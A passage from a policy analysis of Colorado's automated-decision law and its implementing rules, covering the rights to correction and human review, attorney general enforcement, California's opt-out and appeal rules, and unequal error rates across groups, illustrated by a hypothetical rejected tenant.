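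The act does not let people correct opinions, predictions or scores. This need not hurt Leila, because the August draft required the company to repeat the decision with the corrected data, which would raise her score to 68. It would hurt someone whose records are accurate but for whom the software wrongly predicts missed rent, because that person has no records to correct and must rely on the reviewer.

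The August draft treated two such cases differently. In one example, a tenant who has always paid on time loses a lease renewal because of the software's prediction. The reviewer suspects a malfunction and has to audit the software, and if the company cannot fix the fault, it must judge the tenant's evidence afresh. In the other, a shop refuses a customer a store card because of a low credit score. The reviewer confirms that the software worked as intended and may end the review there. This is hard to reconcile with the act's requirement to consider the primary evidence.

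Finally, the company can say that a review is not commercially reasonable, a phrase the act does not define. NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, wanted the rules to take account of the number of decisions, the company's size, the cost and the supply of qualified reviewers. Letting a high number of decisions weigh against review would be perverse, because the companies that automate most would then owe the least review.

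Reviews would also probably take a modest amount of staff time. If a company refuses 9,000 applicants a year and one in nine asks for a review, as in Medicare Advantage, it has 1,000 cases. At half an hour each, they would take 500 hours, or about a quarter of one employee's year. Difficult cases would take longer, especially if they required an audit of the software, but many others would require checking only one document.

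The August draft listed seven factors to weigh, including the harm, whether it can be undone and the cost. It put the burden of proof on the deployer and presumed that a review was reasonable when someone suffered a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as a low-income tenant losing their home. Leila's landlord could argue that she lost only one apartment and can apply for others, although the same eviction entry may get those applications rejected too.

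### Enforcement by one office

If the company ignores Leila's request, she cannot sue it under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce her rights to notice, correction and review. If the attorney general thinks the company can cure the violation, the office must send it a notice and wait 60 days before taking action. The company could avoid a penalty by reviewing Leila's file on the last day. The notice and waiting period are not required for knowing or repeated violations, and the requirement ends for all violations in 2030.

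A chance to cure is reasonable for a small landlord that used the wrong form. It works badly for a missed review, because a later review cannot give Leila back the months she spent looking for a home. It also gives companies little reason to comply before someone complains.

The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the act would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee. An office with so little extra capacity cannot pursue many individual complaints. It could do more by demanding review records from a few large deployers and checking a random sample. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions and cure periods, but those figures will not show how many people asked for a review or how often reviewers changed a decision.

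Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups at the October hearing asked for more time to comply. The attorney general's office had offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjusted. Crenshaw replied that this promise would not bind the office later, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules were published, or for staged deadlines with human review among the first. The businesses' concern was legitimate, since the final rules came only six weeks before the act took effect. Staged deadlines would have been a fair solution, provided the wait for human review was short.

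The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, pressed in the opposite direction. In July it asked for rules that would close loopholes in the act (EPIC, 2026). In October it called the proposed rules a positive step but warned that deployers could still use several provisions to avoid responsibility for harm, according to a later EPIC statement. Leila's case supports the warning, because several of her difficulties come from the act itself and the attorney general cannot remove them by rule. For example, a rule can require a clearer notice but cannot give her a right to sue.

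Mills writes that enforcement has been suspended since xAI's lawsuit. But that suit challenged the old law, and the attorney general's office kept preparing to apply the new one starting in January.

### California's opt-out and appeal

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's but cover fewer businesses and fewer tools. They apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado has no such size limit and also covers nonprofits.

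California's rules apply only if the software also substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. In Colorado, software that assists such a person can still be covered. A Californian landlord could therefore avoid the rules by giving staff real discretion, which would be good if staff used it. If they only appeared to use it, an applicant would struggle to prove that the rules applied.

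Where California's rules do apply, a business must either let people opt out of the automated decision beforehand or let them appeal to a human who can overturn it. It must also explain the alternative process before the decision. An opt-out would suit Leila better than Colorado's review, because a person would consider her application while the apartment was still available. But the business chooses whether to offer an opt-out or an appeal, and few applicants would opt out if they expected to lose the apartment while waiting longer for an answer.

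Under one exception, a business need not offer either option if it uses a tool solely to assess people's ability to perform, for admission or hiring, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. This weakens the rights of job applicants, but it gives employers that want to rely on the exception a reason to measure how well the tool predicts performance and whether it treats groups differently. Colorado's act contains no comparable incentive.

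A separate California measure, SB 947, concerns automated discipline and dismissal at work. A dismissed employee, like Karim, would benefit most from a review before the decision.

### Unequal results across groups

Even if every review in Colorado went well, the act would do little about software that makes more mistakes for one group than another. Suppose a landlord's software assesses 1,000 reliable tenants from each of two groups. Suppose also that one in ten of the people it wrongly refuses asks for a review, and that reviewers correct four in five of those refusals.

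| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable tenants wrongly refused | 50 | 150 |
| Ask for a review | 5 | 15 |
| Refusals corrected | 4 | 12 |
| Still wrongly refused | 46 | 138 |

Reliable tenants in group B are three times as likely as those in group A to be wrongly refused, both before and after the reviews. If they ask for reviews less often, perhaps because they have less time or trust the process less, the difference grows. None of the reviewers did anything wrong, but each saw only one file. The act also does not require the landlord to change its software after losing many reviews for the same reason.

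The old law would not have guaranteed a better result. Amsterdam assessed Smart Check thoroughly, and the model still failed on live applications. But a landlord that had to show reasonable care against discrimination would have had good reason to count wrong refusals in each group. The defence for organisations that fixed their own violations would also have given it a reason to correct any problems it found.

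The new act confirms that people can still sue both deployers and developers under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws when software has materially influenced a decision. Courts divide responsibility according to fault, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way the developer intended or agreed to. The act generally voids contract terms that would shift one company's liability for its own part in the discrimination to the other. Companies cannot defend themselves by pointing out that they followed the act or that a computer made the decision.

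These provisions are useful, particularly the ban on shifting liability, which gives both companies a reason to test the software. But Leila would have difficulty getting evidence, because she knows about only one refusal. The act requires deployers to keep records for three years to show that they complied, but they can do that without ever calculating error rates by group. She would probably have to sue and then ask the court to order disclosure of the data, as the plaintiffs did in the Lokken case.

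In lending, the federal regulator has stopped using such data to identify discrimination. Colorado could fill part of this gap without restoring all of SB 24-205 by requiring large deployers to compare their wrong refusals across groups once a year and send the results to the attorney general. Independent reviewers would identify the wrong refusals by reassessing a random sample of applications. A separate Colorado law already prohibits unfair discrimination through insurers' algorithms and predictive models, so a duty that extends beyond individual complaints would not be new in the state.
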